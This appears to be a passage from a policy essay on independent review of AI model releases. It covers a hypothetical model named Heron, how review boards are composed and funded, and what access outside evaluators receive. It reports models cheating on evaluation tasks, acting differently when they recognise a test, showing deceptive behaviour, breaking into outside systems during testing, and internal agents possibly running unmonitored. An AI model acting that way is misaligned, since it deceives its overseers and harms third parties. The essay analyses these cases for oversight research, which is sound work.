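Sorting cases by risk leaves the board more time for the difficult ones. Under the NeurIPS proposal, the full panel reviews only the most important claims when there are too many requests, and a single expert or a partner organisation handles the rest. The Partnership on AI also wants a fast route for low-risk work, because researchers will avoid a review that is too cumbersome. Heron belongs with the full panel, since nobody can recall its weights once they are released.

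### Deliberation

At the doctor's request, the evaluator spends ten days repeating its English-only refusal tests in eight other languages, and finds that Heron is much easier to talk out of refusing in three of them. This makes little difference to the risk of publishing the weights, since fine-tuning can remove the refusals anyway, but it matters a good deal if people will use Heron through the developer's servers, where refusals are one of the main safeguards.

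The developer's representative argues that withholding Heron would achieve nothing, because anyone who wants a model with these skills can already download one. This argument has some support from OpenAI's tests of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before its release in August 2025. On questions about practical know-how in laboratory biology, that model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), and open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well.

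The biosecurity specialist replies that the claim can be tested. The evaluator fine-tunes the strongest downloadable model in the same way as Heron and asks both models the same questions. In this story Heron does noticeably better, so publishing it would add to the risk. If they had scored the same, the case for delay would have been much weaker.

The reviewers then discuss how large the added risk is. Tse and colleagues suggest considering where people will use a model, who might misuse it, what it would enable them to do, and how well society could cope. They also point out that the biggest open-weight models need so much computing power that mainly well-resourced groups can misuse them. Heron is small enough to run on a single hospital server, which is why the clinics want it, but this also means an attacker could afford to run it.

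### Split votes and the recommendation

Reviewers can recommend more than a yes or no, and they will often deadlock if limited to those two choices. The Partnership on AI lists several alternatives to immediate publication. A developer can wait until it has safeguards in place, release in stages, wait for a particular event (such as another group publishing something similar), announce a fixed release date in advance, or set a date to reconsider.

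The biosecurity specialist drafts the compromise sketched in the first section. Hospitals and universities would get hosted access now, everyone would get a smaller version, and the board would review the full weights again in six months. The draft adds extra filters in the three weak languages. The professor and the developer's representative agree. The doctor and the language advocate vote against it because clinics without a reliable internet connection would have to rely on the smaller version, which has much less medical knowledge.

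The vote is three to two, and the outcome depends on the voting rules the board adopted long before the Heron case. Under a simple majority, the recommendation passes. If the board requires two thirds, it needs four votes out of five, so it makes no recommendation and the developer publishes everything as planned on day 42. Schuett and colleagues warn that demanding a large majority can bias a board towards inaction. Inaction by an advisory board favours the developer, but the same deadlock would have stopped the release if the developer had needed the board's approval.

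The developer's representative also cast the deciding vote. The other four reviewers split two to two, so the company in effect decided the review of its own plan. It voted for more caution than it had originally wanted, but it could have voted the other way. A developer's representative can supply facts and arguments without a vote, and Schuett and colleagues describe boards on which some members only advise. If the representative had no vote, the board would need an odd number of outside reviewers to avoid ties.

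Under the plan by Liang and colleagues, the chairs would read the five reviews and write a recommendation without a vote by the reviewers. This avoids deadlock but gives the chairs a lot of influence. A careless summary could also make a divided panel look unanimous, which publishing the number of reviewers on each side and the dissent would prevent. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to let evaluators say how their conclusions differ from each other's and from those of company staff. Reviewers have at least as much reason to report their disagreements, because they disagree about values as well as facts. Heron's developer could also respond to the dissent, for example by offering the clinics encrypted machines that run the full model offline.

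### The developer's reply and publication

The board sends its recommendation on day 30. The developer can accept all or part of it, or publish the full weights anyway, but must give its reasons in writing.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) relies on the same mechanism for a different purpose. It proposes an independent body that would read AI companies' answers about who holds control and say whether those answers are sound. The body could not stop a company, but it could show publicly that the company was going ahead without an answer. Under its draft terms, the body would dissolve if no laboratory or fund took part within two years. This is sensible, since such a body has no work unless companies volunteer.

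The departure is visible only if somebody is free to publish it. The board and the developer therefore need to agree on publication terms at the start, before either knows the outcome. In Heron's case, the non-disclosure agreements cover trade secrets and the details of the fine-tuning test, which could help an attacker. They leave the board free to publish the fact of the review, the recommendation, the vote, the dissent and the developer's reply, and it does so a week before the release date. If it waited until after the release, the weights would already be on thousands of computers, and any objections from clinics, customers or employees would come too late.

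A competitor's release could still disrupt the plan. The Partnership on AI describes a hypothetical company that delays a release to work on safeguards, while a rival launches a similar system without any in the meantime. If that happened to Heron in week five, the developer could fairly ask the board to reconsider, because the comparison with other downloadable models would no longer be valid.

### Review after changes

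The developer accepts the recommendation but trains Heron for another week to improve its medical advice before giving hospitals access. The reviewers have not seen the resulting model. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning even on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards, so the earlier test results may no longer apply.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government on research that could be misused, has faced a similar situation. It once recommended removing parts of a study before publication, then reversed its advice after receiving a revised manuscript. The Partnership on AI observes that, as a result, nobody knows whether the original advice would have had any effect. The reversal does show that a board can change its advice when a submission is revised, provided that it sees the new version.

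Heron's board needs a way to detect new versions of the model. One method is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. Any change to the file produces a completely different code. The Partnership on AI suggests hashes for a different purpose, to let researchers who delay a paper prove later that they had written it. If the board published the hash of the weights it had reviewed, anyone who downloaded Heron could check whether they had the same file. Converting the file to another format also changes the hash, so the contract would have to list which changes require a new review, including further training but not a new file format.

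Users of a hosted model never see its file, so they cannot check its hash. Mozilla mentions the risk that a company gives researchers a slightly different model from the one the public uses, and a developer could do the same to a board's reviewers. The reviewers would have to rely on the developer's records or repeat some of their tests on the live service.

The board also has to plan for the second review in six months. It could ask for six months of records from the hosted service, a new comparison with the best downloadable models, and a report on what the clinics went without. It should say what happens if nobody calls the meeting. The developer could publish the weights without consulting the board again if the recommendation lapses after six months, but if it stays in force until the board replaces it, Heron could remain closed for years because the reviewers were busy with other cases.

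## Who sits on the reviewing body and who pays for it

The developer's representative cast the deciding vote on Heron, but changing any other reviewer could also have changed the outcome, because each member brings their own interests and knowledge that the others lack. If a second security specialist had replaced the doctor, the vote would probably have been four to one, and the clinics' objection might never have come up.

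### What each group brings

| Group | What it knows | What it wants | What the body loses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | How it trained the model and what went wrong | To release on schedule | Quick answers, and advice the developer can carry out |
| Rival developers | How to build and test a comparable model | To slow a competitor or learn its secrets | Outsiders who can recognise a bad excuse |
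| Academics | Research methods | Models to study, computing power, grants | Someone to ask whether a test measures what it should |
| Civil society | Law, rights, and how companies kept earlier promises | Progress for its cause | Members whose job is to object |
| Affected communities | How people use the model and where it fails them | Protection, and often the model's benefits too | Harms and uses that nobody else would think of |
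| Government | Secret intelligence about attackers | Security, economic advantage, sometimes the model itself | Warning of threats that outsiders cannot see |

Rival developers are the most awkward members. One might exaggerate Heron's risks to gain time for its own model, or go easy on Heron because its own model will be reviewed next month. Competitors who jointly decide when one of them may launch a product also risk breaking competition law. A former employee of a rival would have much of the same knowledge and no product to protect, but might still own shares in the company. Even academics, who look more neutral, can have ties to a developer. A machine-learning professor may depend on a developer's models for research and have former students on its staff.

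Civil society is too varied for one seat to represent. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares four open letters from the second half of 2026 that asked for more oversight of AI. Nearly 1,400 employees of AI companies signed one that focused on the race between companies and between countries. In another, 84 academics, organisations and technical experts based mainly outside the West added that the race worsens social and economic inequality. (Pielemeier directs the Global Network Initiative, which co-leads the project behind this second letter.) The four letters had relatively few signatories in common, so a reviewing body that recruited from only one list would hear only some of these concerns.

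Affected communities are even harder to represent, because a general-purpose model affects almost everyone and nobody has elected a spokesperson. An essay published by Just Security proposes "user councils" as one of several counterweights to companies and states. Meta's Oversight Board rules on disputed social media posts, and under its charter (2023), every panel in a standard case has at least one member from the region concerned. That member knows the local language and politics but has no mandate from the people there. Unpaid seats also favor people whose employers give them time to serve.

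Government officials may know which criminals or foreign states are trying to misuse models, but other members may defer to them, and users abroad may distrust a panel that includes them. *Oversight Board Membership Selection Process* (Harris, 2019) reports that Facebook (now Meta) screened out serving officials, government lobbyists and senior party figures when recruiting its Oversight Board. An AI review could instead let an official brief the reviewers and leave before the vote.

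### How companies capture their reviewers

A reviewing body can be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the interests of those it reviews, without any bribery. The easiest way for a company to get a friendly panel is to choose the members itself. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the conflict of interest that arises when developers pick their own safety auditors. A company choosing between two well-qualified professors will naturally prefer the one it finds more reasonable. The usual safeguard is to let sitting members choose new ones, but somebody still has to appoint the first members, and whoever does so may favour people like themselves.

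A second problem is that reviewers may favour the companies that pay them. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) give the example of Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees, and ignored signs of fraud. They add that research on financial auditing has found that such incentives systematically bias findings in management's favour, even without fraud. The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions are meant to rule out the most blatant conflicts of interest. AI companies may not own or govern the evaluators who work inside them, do other significant business with those evaluators, or make any payment depend on the findings.

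A fixed fee meets all of those conditions, but the evaluator still hopes for the next contract. Koivula and Tlaie would therefore rotate assessors after a set period. Rotation works best with many qualified firms, but few organisations can test the most advanced models. Each new assessor must also spend time learning what the last one already knew.

Even unpaid reviewers may soften a harsh report to keep their access to future models. The staged release board was meant to reduce this danger. The AI Evaluator Forum asks for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues even when an evaluator's conclusions are unflattering. These measures would help, but a company can also retaliate by answering questions slowly or inviting a different evaluator next time, and this kind of retaliation is hard to prove.

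Reviewers may also hope for a job at the company, or still own shares in it from a previous job there. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) gives the example of Page Hedley, who was a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, worked at a university research centre and a charitable funder, and now runs Guidelight, a nonprofit that works on AI standards. The usual remedy is a waiting period between reviewing a company and working for it. A long wait would discourage many good candidates, since much of the relevant experience is inside the companies.

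The least noticeable way for a developer to capture reviewers is through the information it gives them. If the developer supplies everything they read, they may come to see the model as it does. A right to request more information is the safeguard, but reviewers cannot request a document they do not know exists, and the developer may be the one who decides whether a request is reasonable.

Disclosing conflicts of interest helps with all of these problems but does not remove the conflicts. The evaluator METR sensibly asks whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment" if METR published the full details of a conflict (quoted in Bak-Coleman). But METR applies this test to its own staff, so outsiders have to trust its answer.

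Independence also does little good if the reviewers' task is too narrow. In September 2026, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warned that a badly designed system could miss the main sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cited a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Even an honest auditor can therefore give a company a clean report on an unimportant question, which the company can then advertise.

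### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has had more money and lasted longer than any comparable body in AI. Since 2020 it has ruled on whether Meta was right to remove or leave up particular posts on Facebook and Instagram, and later Threads. In July 2026 the board had 20 members (Oversight Board, 2026), half the number Facebook originally planned.

In 2019, Meta put $130 million into a Delaware trust to fund the Oversight Board for six years, according to Lawfare. The trust owns a company that pays the members and employs the staff. Meta later contributed another $150 million. The Oversight Board says Meta cannot take any of this money back, and the trust can spend it only on the board. Members' pay does not depend on how they rule.

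The trust protects the board from punishment for any particular ruling, but only until the money runs out. Under the Oversight Board's bylaws (2025), Meta decides on future funding after reading the trust's annual reports. In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut funding significantly, had signalled further cuts in 2027 and 2028, and might then stop funding the board. Meta was also referring fewer cases. Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”* (2026) reported that the options under discussion included a full split, after which the board would serve other platforms and find its own funding.

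The immediate crisis passed in May, when the board's co-chair announced additional funding to last through 2028. *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding* (Carozza) does not give the sum. The previous commitment, made in 2024, was for at least $30 million a year over three years (Tolomia, 2026, *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*). There is no evidence that the negotiations influenced a ruling, but a board whose staff expect layoffs has an obvious reason not to annoy the company that could prevent them.

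Meta's control over membership has weakened. It chose the first co-chairs, who then worked with it to choose the other members. A law firm screened candidates for conflicts of interest, such as having worked for Facebook or owning a large stake in it. Now a committee of members proposes candidates, the whole board votes on them, and the trustees make the formal appointments. Carozza and San Martín report in *Oversight Board Leadership Update* that under this newer process, fellow members selected the most recent co-chair, Khaled Mansour, in 2026, and the trustees appointed him.

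Members serve three-year terms, up to nine years in total. Removing a member requires a violation of the code of conduct, a two-thirds vote of the board and the trustees' consent. The charter forbids the trustees to remove anyone because of a ruling. Administrative Law Matters' *Facebook and its Oversight Board* criticized the original charter for not including a standard for the trustees to use in renewing members' terms. The bylaws have since largely settled this by making renewal automatic for members who want it and have fulfilled their contractual duties.

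Meta still appoints the Oversight Board's trustees. Most of those listed on the board's *How We Are Governed* page have backgrounds in law, human rights or business, but the chair, Stephen Neal, is also listed as a director of Nvidia, which sells AI chips to Meta and most of its competitors. His Nvidia role would matter a good deal if the same trust oversaw reviews of AI models, though it hardly matters in a dispute about a Facebook post.

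The board's rulings on posts are binding, and Meta must carry them out within seven days unless doing so would break the law. The board's policy recommendations are advisory, but Meta must respond to them publicly within 60 days. Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025 (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*), and by the board's own count the company has adopted about three quarters in whole or in part. Because "in part" can cover very small changes, that figure probably overstates both the board's influence and Meta's compliance.

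Meta can make major content decisions without its Oversight Board. In the largest recent one, in January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg ended fact-checking in the United States and loosened the rules on hate speech without consulting the board. Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta's Oversight Board to resign in protest* reports that a coalition of more than 250 campaigners, researchers and fact-checkers urged the members to resign together. Most of Axon's ethics board had resigned together after that company similarly bypassed them, but the Oversight Board's members stayed and publicly criticized the changes in April. By staying, they kept their power over individual posts but risked making Meta's oversight look stronger than it was.

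Several members now want AI companies to accept something similar. In October 2026 the board addressed an open letter to the people building AI, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (Oversight Board, 2026). A month earlier, *Tying Tech to the Mast* (Nossel, 2026), written by a board member, drew on the board's experience to assess what effective AI oversight would require. The title refers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens. A company can similarly give up some control before it is tempted to keep it. Nossel had argued earlier that the constitution Anthropic wrote for its model Claude lacks any means of enforcement.

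In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, two other members, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), propose that overseers control their own membership and come from around the world. They should serve fixed, staggered terms and be removable only for misconduct or a similar cause. Their funding should be irrevocable. The company should have to follow some of their decisions and respond publicly to the rest. The overseers should judge the company by standards it cannot change for convenience, such as international human rights law, and publish their reasons.

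The board's history suggests that a reviewing body for AI would also need a funding commitment that always extends several years ahead, because a company can let even irrevocable funding run out. The reviewers would then remain funded for several years after a developer decided to stop paying.

There are two reasons for caution about copying Meta's Oversight Board. Restoring a post costs Meta almost nothing, while a developer could lose many of its customers if a model is delayed for six weeks. Meta's compliance with more than 200 rulings is therefore weak evidence that an AI company would comply with one expensive ruling. The board's members also have an interest in whether AI companies adopt their approach, because the board is looking for new work. Some AI companies have privately signalled that they would be open to working with it, according to Engadget's *Meta isn't setting its Oversight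 Board free just yet*, but Meta would have to agree to changes in the board's governing documents. As of April 2026, it had not agreed. The members have spent five years learning confidential details of Meta's systems, and Meta now competes with the companies they would advise.

### Google's advisory council

On 26 March 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight people, all of whom it had chosen itself. The council would advise on difficult questions such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Its members included the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the former diplomat William Burns.

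Two appointments were immediately controversial. Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and had campaigned against legal protections for transgender people. Dyan Gibbens ran a drone company, and Google appointed her less than a year after employee protests had led it to give up a military contract for analysing drone footage. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove James. Acquisti withdrew within days, and Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had met.

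There was a case for appointing James, because a council meant to reflect society in a country where about half the voters are conservative should probably include some conservatives. The petitioners objected that James opposed the rights of people whom AI systems already treat badly, for example by misclassifying their gender, and that nobody on the council spoke for them. The underlying disagreement was about whether a broad membership is meant to represent the range of public opinion or to protect the people with the most to lose.

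No choice of members would have satisfied everyone, but a better process for choosing them might have helped the council survive. Facebook consulted widely, took public recommendations and published its selection criteria before naming anyone to its board. Google had no such process, so critics could treat every appointment as reflecting the company's own views. Google could also end the council with a blog post, because the council had no money or legal existence of its own.

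### Who should pay

The simplest arrangement is for each developer to pay for its own review, as companies already do for financial audits. Funding is then available whenever there is a review to do. But as the Enron case shows, a reviewer may be lenient with a client that pays it, and a dissatisfied client can also switch to another reviewer. AI Frontiers favours compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimated a model's risks would lose its own money, so it has a reason to assess them carefully. However, insurers care only about harms for which somebody could successfully sue, and a catastrophe could be too large for any of them to cover.

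Much of the current work depends on philanthropy, which removes the need for fees from developers. Koivula and Tlaie consider it too unpredictable and too small to support a whole profession. Bak-Coleman doubts that it brings independence. Many of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve member organisations grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much research on catastrophic risks from AI. Bak-Coleman finds billionaires who both invest in AI companies and fund charities that support evaluators, and staff who move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman suggests that people would laugh if a charity funded by oil investors set up the inspectors of BP and Shell.

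The map shows connections but does not identify any finding that they distorted. Bak-Coleman's argument is about structure and public trust, and it is strong on those grounds. The likely bias is also less obvious than the oil comparison implies. Donors who fear that AI could destroy humanity have little reason to want lenient reviews, but they may prefer to fund tests for bioweapons risks over tests for discrimination or poor medical advice in Swahili. A panel that relied on their money could examine some harms strictly and largely overlook others.

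A publicly funded reviewing body doesn't have to depend on companies and donors, but it does depend on politicians. *AI Governance* (2026) calls government bodies politically fragile and cites the American AI Safety Institute, which the government dismantled and repurposed. A government can also help reviewers without paying them. In *Send Them In*, Leicht wants the American government to secure outside evaluators' access to the leading laboratories, so that evaluators would no longer need the laboratories to invite them.

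A levy makes every company in an industry pay, whether or not it likes the reviewer. After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to supervise auditors and funded it with compulsory fees on listed companies, in proportion to their market value. No company can threaten to withdraw its share. A levy of this kind needs a law, though, and an industry that dislikes the results can lobby to change it. (Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-funded standards body for AI.)

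Koivula and Tlaie propose a version that companies could start voluntarily. Each leading developer would pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which by their 2025 figures comes to between $10 million and $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would choose and pay the assessors. The sums are realistic, since one company's contribution at the upper end would cover a body as expensive as the Oversight Board.

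Their model is the TÜV, the German system of technical inspection. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. The insurance matters because members who share the cost of each other's accidents want strict inspections of everyone's boilers. Developers who paid into the AI fund would not share each other's losses, so they would have less reason to want strict assessors.

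The TÜV's successors became commercial firms that charge their clients. In 2018 the Brazilian subsidiary of one of them, TÜV SÜD, certified a mining dam at Brumadinho as stable while working for the mine's owner. The dam collapsed four months later and killed about 270 people. This supports Koivula and Tlaie's insistence that the fund should hire the assessors, because the TÜV name and its long tradition did not protect people when the client was paying.

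A pooled fund still leaves the assessors dependent on the industry as a whole. If three companies provided most of the money, they could jointly threaten to leave the fund after several unwelcome reports. A compulsory levy paid into a fund that chooses the assessors would deal with both problems, which makes it the strongest of these arrangements in theory. It is also the only one that needs both new legislation and a new institution.

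### Whether a broad panel can judge technical evidence

A well-funded, independent panel may still not understand what it is reviewing. Most members of Heron's panel could not design a test of laboratory skills or notice a flaw in one. The AI Evaluator Forum asks for several evaluation organisations with deep technical expertise in each important area of risk, a standard that a doctor or a human rights lawyer would not meet.

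The usual reply is that the panel does not have to run the tests. Judges decide cases about bridges and drugs without being engineers or chemists, because expert witnesses explain the evidence and lawyers question them. Members of the Oversight Board are mainly experts on free speech and human rights, but they can similarly call on outside specialists, commission research and rely on staff who know how automated systems work. The doctor on Heron's panel could not have run the refusal tests but prompted the ones that changed the recommendation.

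This reply works well when the specialists agree. But suppose one evaluator finds that Heron lets beginners complete 30% more of a dangerous laboratory procedure than a search engine does, and another puts the figure at 5%. A panel without technical members might settle on a figure in between, which neither result supports. A biologist might see that the first evaluator had tested students who already had laboratory training and the second had tested novices. Both figures could then be right, and the panel would have to decide which group it was more worried about.

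A broad panel needs at least two or three technical members, since a single one could mislead the others without anyone noticing. It also needs money to repeat a crucial test with an evaluator it chooses itself. If the panel hears only from specialists chosen by the developer, lay members will find it very hard to tell whether their reassurances are sound or just suit the developer.

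## What reviewers are allowed to see and test

Even if Heron's panel hires its own evaluator, the evaluator can examine only what the developer allows. Testing the model's answers requires only a login. Judging whether the company's own tests support its claims requires internal documents and conversations with staff, which companies have only recently begun to offer. Some evaluators cannot get even a login. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) compared 13 developers in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* and found that only some let outsiders assess models before release.

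### Levels of access

The lowest level of access is to the finished model, usually through an API. This lets reviewers discover some of the model's abilities, but not all of them. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains why. A model that completes a task certainly has that ability, but if it fails, the testers may simply have given it poor instructions, so tests establish only a minimum. A model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do as well on similar questions, but its score is a poor guide to how it would perform in real attacks, which aren't drawn from a standard set.

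METR (2026) ran into this limit with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. METR gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR had too few harder tasks ready to show where the model's abilities ended.

The developer risks little at this level, except that news of an unreleased model could leak. The evaluator's risk is that the developer could record the test questions and train its next model to pass them. UK AISI suggests guarantees that companies will not log its tests.

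A version without safeguards shows what the model could do for someone who got past its refusals. Heron's refusals are easy to remove, so this version is the better guide to the harm its open weights could cause. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training, which the company used to measure how well the model could run a simulated covert influence campaign. The developer worries about theft, because anyone who stole the evaluator's login would have a capable model that refuses almost nothing. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March, which gave access only to public models, and in May tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake.

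Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Reviewers who can read this reasoning can look for signs of how the model reached its answer and whether it recognised that it was being tested. This matters for judging alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends, because a model that recognises a test may behave worse outside it. METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 mainly on this point. It thought awareness of testing might have made the results less reliable, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed. Developers that show the reasoning risk helping rivals train their own models on it.

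Reviewers who are allowed to fine-tune a model can measure how much work it takes to undo the safeguards, as Heron's evaluator did. Further training can also bring out abilities that the model did not show when testers only asked for them. Anderljung and colleagues say reviewers need to be able to fine-tune the model and to use the base model, which is the model before the developer trains it to be a helpful assistant. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers during fine-tuning, but the reviewers may still produce a more dangerous model than the one they came to test.

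With the weights, or at least a view of the calculations inside the model, reviewers can look for things that its answers may never reveal. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* lists suppressed abilities, covert mechanisms and dangerous knowledge that the developer tried to remove but did not. Developers refuse because the weights are their most valuable trade secret and they cannot recall a stolen copy. The paper proposes a compromise in three parts:

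- The model runs on hardware that keeps it confidential even while it is working.
- A standard interface gives evaluators measurements of the model's internal activity without the parameters themselves.
- A controlled exit for results limits how much anyone could smuggle out.

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, also argue that reviewers need to see inside models to find hidden risks. The secrecy objection is weak in Heron's case. The developer plans to release the weights publicly in six weeks, so it loses little by giving them to a few reviewers first.

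Internal test results let reviewers check whether the company's conclusion follows from its evidence. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, calls this confirmation and distinguishes it from testing a model again with independent methods. METR (2026) did this for Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automating AI research and decided that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One weakness was a survey about use of the model. METR criticised its sample size, wording and coarse questions, and had found in earlier research that people answer such surveys inaccurately. According to its updated review (2026), METR had seen a draft of an internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. A company that gives reviewers this much access may reveal methods that help competitors, and its reasoning may be criticised in public.

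Staff can explain what nobody wrote down, such as which results worried them and which tests they dropped for lack of time. They can also tell reviewers which documents to ask for. But the company gives up some control over what outsiders learn, because a candid employee may disclose more than its lawyers would like.

More access can also endanger people who have nothing to do with the review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet while using an outside party's test environment, and had then broken into the real systems of three organisations. An evaluator therefore needs secure facilities as well as permission.

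### What evaluators received before recent releases

Apollo Research (2026) notes that several leading companies have voluntarily given some evaluators early access. METR takes no payment for this work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, and it usually publishes what access it received. The table covers its report on Claude Mythos 5, its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026), and three later reports from 2026 on Claude Mythos 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2.

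| Model | Report | What METR received | Limits METR stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | API access and a little information from Anthropic | Its tests could not show where the model's abilities ended |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | The final model, a "railfree" version, the raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire | Cheating by the model made the main measurement unreliable |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | 10 business days with visible reasoning, 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and a staff interview | A preliminary assessment with few tests of METR's own |
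| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 10 business days of API access, which METR used for five tasks | No check of Anthropic's policy thresholds and no verdict on alignment |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | API access, a questionnaire and a staff interview | Observations from 23 September, on an early version |

Ten business days is about half the time Heron's board has. Anderljung and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was evaluated for six months before release, and they wanted at least as much outside scrutiny for every leading model. That would be hard to arrange now. Anthropic went from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 in five months, so reviewers would have to start long before a model was finished, or the company would have to release models less often.

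UK AISI has considered starting early by doing most of its testing on a "proxy", an earlier model similar to the one the developer will release. It admits that nobody has settled how similar the two must be. METR's work on Mythos 5.2 shows the difficulty, where nearly seven weeks passed between METR's observations and the published report.

A more serious case came in May 2025. Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting deceptive behaviour, tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it. Anthropic's system card attributed most of the problem to a fault that the company had since corrected, and Anthropic released a later version. The correction may well have worked, but Apollo's warning was about the early version, and readers had to rely on Anthropic's account of how the released one differed.

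Even generous access can produce an unclear answer. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon: roughly, how long a task would take a skilled person if the model has an even chance of completing it. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depends on how METR counts such attempts:

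- If cheating counts as failure, the time horizon is about 11 hours.
- If it counts as success, the figure is more than 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure.
- If METR discards those attempts, the estimate is 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 hours to 11,400.

METR trusted none of these numbers. It based its conclusion that the model could not fully automate AI research partly on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and partly on the long-term trend.

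METR was somewhat reassured by the cheating because OpenAI had detected and reported similar misbehaviour inside the company. A future model that misbehaved less might be safer, or it might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks evaluators can't determine which from ordinary pre-release tests and would have to examine the company's internal systems.

### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

METR had begun examining those systems by 2026. According to METR's *Updates*, a member of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. For a separate pilot, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own without anyone knowing, at least on a small scale.

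Anthropic has gradually given METR more to read. In October 2025, it published METR's review alongside its own risk assessment, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). By March 2026, it was sharing an unredacted internal report with METR (METR, 2026). On 15 October, *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, intended to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems.

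Anthropic has given six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Dmytro Syzov, writing in Ukrainian (2026), reports that they can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors and that the company encourages staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. He also quotes the terms for publication, under which Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports and can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model design. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

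Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. It pays Accenture to place evaluators inside the company but says pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

The company compares the scheme to the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks. The comparison is somewhat generous, because bank examiners have legal authority, while METR takes part by invitation. A week after the announcement, Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asked whether the approach would create meaningful oversight. One way to judge this comes from Anderljung and colleagues, who argue that a developer must give up some control over who the reviewers are, what they examine, what access they get and what happens to the results. Anthropic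 has given up a good deal of control over the results, but it still chooses its evaluators and decides how much access each one gets. Anderljung and colleagues write that whoever controls access has "de-facto veto power" over the scrutiny.

### Shared tests

Six people with company laptops can learn a great deal about one developer, but their findings are hard to compare with those of another team elsewhere. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said of Anthropic's scheme that evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes.

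MLCommons, a consortium that develops benchmarks, is setting up the AILuminate Global Assurance Program to supply such tests. The program's backers include KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. Developers will be able to run the tests before release, first for practice while they adjust a model and then officially for a verified result. The questions are private, so developers cannot easily train on them, and they are hard enough that models do not already score near the maximum. MLCommons plans to condense the results into a risk label for buyers and other non-specialists. It presents this as the missing part of existing standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, which prescribes procedures for managing AI but no measurements to show that a particular model is acceptable.

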